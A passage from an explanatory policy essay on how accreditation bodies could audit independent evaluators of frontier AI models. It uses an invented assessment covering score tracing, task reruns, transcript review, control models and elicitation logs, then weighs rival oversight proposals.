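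The model's identity is harder to confirm. The logs contain only the name that the developer's server returned, so the developer has to confirm which checkpoint answered. The assessor can also compare the logs with the developer's invoice, which the evaluator did not write. If the logs add up to 600 million tokens and the developer billed for 900 million, the other 300 million need an explanation. They were probably used for tuning, but they could also come from a complete run that the evaluator never reported.

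A trace of this kind would reveal arithmetic mistakes, missing attempts and mixed versions, but not a bad prompt that the evaluator had recorded accurately.

The assessors then choose 10 of the 50 tasks at random and have the evaluator run each one ten more times. With the within-task variance used earlier (0.1175), the standard error of the difference between the old and new scores on those tasks is about 5 points, so chance alone could separate them by nearly 10 points. A rerun of this size would reveal a harness that has broken since the report, but a loss of 5 points would go unnoticed.

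Single tasks can give a clearer signal. If the model solved a task in all ten original attempts, its true success rate is probably above 74 per cent. If so, five failures in a row would happen by chance less than once in 850 times. Assessors should therefore add a few tasks that the model always solved and run those first.

A rerun also repeats any error built into the method, such as Singapore's faulty extraction of answers in the joint exercise. The developer may have withdrawn the model since the report. The assessors could then use an older open-weight model that the evaluator had tested, but this would check only the harness.

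### Thirty failures in an afternoon

The model failed 350 times. If each transcript takes 15 minutes, the two assessors can read 30 between them in a little under four hours. If one failure in ten is spurious, caused by something like a refusal or a missing file, a random sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one spurious failure. The chance falls to 45 per cent if only one failure in fifty is spurious.

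Missing the rarer fault distorts the score less. A fault that causes one failure in fifty affects 7 attempts, so it lowers the score by at most 1.4 points. A fault that causes one in ten affects 35 attempts and could lower it by up to 7 points.

Spurious failures tend to cluster by task, however, because one bad file can make every attempt at a task fail. The model never solved 20 of the 50 tasks, and these account for 200 of the failures. The assessors would do better to read one transcript from each of those 20 tasks and ten from the others.

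This check would find broken tasks, refusals and tools the model could not operate. It would not show what the model could have done with a tool it never had. The developer may also hide the model's private reasoning, in which case assessors see the commands but not why the model chose them.

Transcripts of successful attacks are dangerous in the wrong hands. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on evaluators and their staff, along with controlled environments that restrict copying. Accreditation bodies would have to accept similar conditions for their assessors.

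### A model the assessors know

Six weeks before the visit, the assessors sent the evaluator a model under a code name. They had trained it on a harmless skill of similar difficulty and measured how often it succeeded, so it served as a positive control. The evaluator tested the model with its standard procedure and reported the results. The assessors had to send it early because tuning prompts can take weeks, and a test during the visit would only have shown that the evaluator could start an evaluation.

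This is the only check in the plan for which the assessors know the right answer beforehand. But one model gives weak evidence, because an evaluator whose procedure finds such skills only half the time would pass half of its assessments. With three different models, it would pass one in eight, if its chances of finding the skills in each model were independent.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding such tests in routine work where feasible, as some forensic laboratories do, to see whether people perform as well when they don't know they are being tested. This would be difficult with AI because the evaluator's engineers would soon notice that the control model was weaker than any model a frontier developer would send them. Somebody would also have to build the control models, keep them secret and replace them after a few uses, and no organisation appears to do that for accreditation bodies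 now.

### The elicitation log and the people behind it

The evaluator's log lists 14 prompts tried before the final run. The history of its prompt folder shows 31. The other 17 may be trivial variants, but until someone explains them, an assessor cannot tell from the log how much work went into the score.

The history also shows that an engineer ran three of the prompts on the 50 final tasks, once per task, before tuning ended. If the three were equally good, chance would make the best one look about 4 points better than it was. The 500 fresh attempts in the final run remove that error, but not any advantage the chosen prompt has on those particular tasks. The evaluator should therefore repeat the final run on unused tasks.

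The log can reveal leaks like this one, unequal effort on different models and a missing rule for when to stop, but not a technique that nobody on the team thought of. To look for one, the technical assessor could spend two hours trying to improve the score on the tuning tasks. A gain of 5 points would show that the evaluator stopped too early, but finding no gain in so short a time would be only weak evidence that the evaluator had done enough.

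Interviews help assessors find out whether staff follow the written procedures. An assessor might ask the engineer who ran the final attempts why the budget was two million tokens. An engineer who can describe where the score levelled off, or what the attacker could afford, understands the method better than one who says the manual specifies the figure. The assessor could also give the engineer a transcript with a planted fault, such as a missing file, and ask what went wrong.

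Staff can also describe pressure that doesn't show up in the logs. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reports. An assessor who hears the same from the invented evaluator's staff should look at what the evaluator cut from its reports. Interviews favor articulate people over nervous ones, whatever their skill with models. A practical exercise reduces that problem more than extra questions do.

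### What the report may claim

On the last afternoon, the assessor checks the wording of the report. In its summary, the evaluator claims that the model "poses little risk to well-defended networks". The evaluator measured success on 50 small web applications with two million tokens per attempt, so the evidence does not support this claim. The evaluator has to remove it or gather more evidence.

Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only within a stated evaluation boundary. The record would list the version of the system, the permitted and excluded uses, the tools that affect its performance and whatever the evaluator did not examine. An assessor could use that list as a checklist. The assessor could also compare the draft the evaluator sent to the developer with the published version to see which sentences changed and in whose favour. The evaluator may need the developer's permission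 to show the drafts and the contract, and an accreditation body could make that permission a condition of applying.

This check does not control how the score is used afterwards, so a developer could still quote the 30 per cent in a press release as proof that its model is safe.

The oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues propose would review evaluators' work and reach one of three verdicts: accepted, accepted with specified corrections, or materially deficient. The invented evaluator would probably get the second. Its mixed harness versions and unsupported sentence are easy to correct. The unexplained prompts are more serious, because the evaluator's claim to have elicited the model well depends on the prompt log. If staff could not reconstruct it, the assessors should leave any statement about the model's best performance out of the scope and accredit the evaluator only for measuring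 the success rate with the stated set-up.

### Start now and improve the rules later

Few people dispute that someone should check evaluators, but there is disagreement about who should do it and when. Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body start with what it can verify today, which is technical expertise, subject knowledge and documented quality management. It would require validated methods as researchers develop them. Each designation would cover defined categories of work, as an accreditation scope does. An accreditation body could take the same approach using ISO/IEC 17025 and a guide to interpreting it for AI, like the one ENISA produced for security laboratories. Everything the invented assessors needed already exists, except the control models.

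The shortage of assessors is a serious difficulty for this plan. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identified specialised auditing organisations only in the United States and the United Kingdom. Assessors would often have to judge former colleagues, and other countries might have no assessors of their own. In a letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, also warned that designating evaluators before their practices mature could privilege particular methods and benchmarks.

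That objection matters less for the checks in the invented assessment, because tracing a score, rerunning tasks and reading failures do not favour any one benchmark. A guide that prescribed a harness or a token budget would be out of date within months, so an accreditation body should let the evaluator choose both and ask it to explain its choices.

### Let evaluators check one another first

Another approach is to build shared practice before anyone issues certificates. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists thinks evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of their work, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators. They urged developers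 to use evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access their own safety staff have.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says one reason not to rush into legal duties is that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. Accreditation could likewise lead evaluators to prepare neat paperwork for the assessors' visit and spend less time on elicitation.

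Evaluators cannot publish their most important logs, but an assessor can read them in confidence. Publishing the 50 private tasks could put the answers in the next model's training data, and publishing transcripts of working attacks would help attackers. An evaluator with something to hide could also publish less. However, hundreds of researchers could look for faults in published logs, whereas an assessor has two days. Evaluators could publish logs from retired tasks and let assessors see those from current tasks.

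### Create a separate body

Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. Their main concern is that developers choose and pay the organisations that assess them. Siegel Singh compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. California's expert group also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors.

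The proposal addresses a weakness that ISO/IEC 17025 largely does not. The standard requires laboratories to be impartial but still lets customers choose among them, so a developer could pick whichever accredited evaluator tends to report the lowest scores. An assessor would not notice this from one evaluator's records.

However, assigning auditors does not show that their methods work. The clearinghouse would need the same technical criteria that accreditation bodies lack, and it would have to recruit from the same small pool of assessors. It would also start without the peer evaluation and international recognition that existing bodies have built over decades. Because participation would be voluntary, developers with the most to hide could stay out. Garcia and Siegel Singh worry about growing partisan influence on federal agencies, and a federal clearinghouse would be exposed to that influence.

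Dividing the work between two bodies would avoid some of this. An existing accreditation body could judge competence under ISO/IEC 17025, and the clearinghouse could collect the fees and choose among the accredited evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar split, in which a separately governed fund administrator pays and assigns evaluators but has no part in deciding who qualifies. They would make the fees compulsory, which would also cover developers who would not opt in.

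### Would a certificate reassure too much?

Some critics doubt that the science can support any official approval yet. The Business Software Alliance wrote that "a state designation can itself convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", and SB 813 requires neither accreditation nor independently validated methods. The alliance has an interest in fewer obligations for its members, and it would accept approval based on established accreditation. But an accreditation certificate can also convey credibility.

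Evaluators themselves acknowledge how little their results show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Neither was speaking about accreditation, but a customer who read that an accredited evaluator had found a model safe would probably not think of these doubts.

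Accreditation bodies could reduce the risk by granting only narrow scopes and by requiring each report to state, next to the accreditation symbol, what the accreditation does not cover. For the invented evaluator, the report might state that the score does not measure how dangerous the model is. Readers could easily overlook that statement, and a developer that quoted only the score would omit it.

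Withholding certificates would not prevent false reassurance either. BSI already sells a "Mark of Trust" for managing the risks of AI products, and six large companies pledged in September to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If no accreditation body offers a suitable scope by then, auditors will have to demonstrate their competence in some other way, and the developers who hire them will be the first to judge whether they have.
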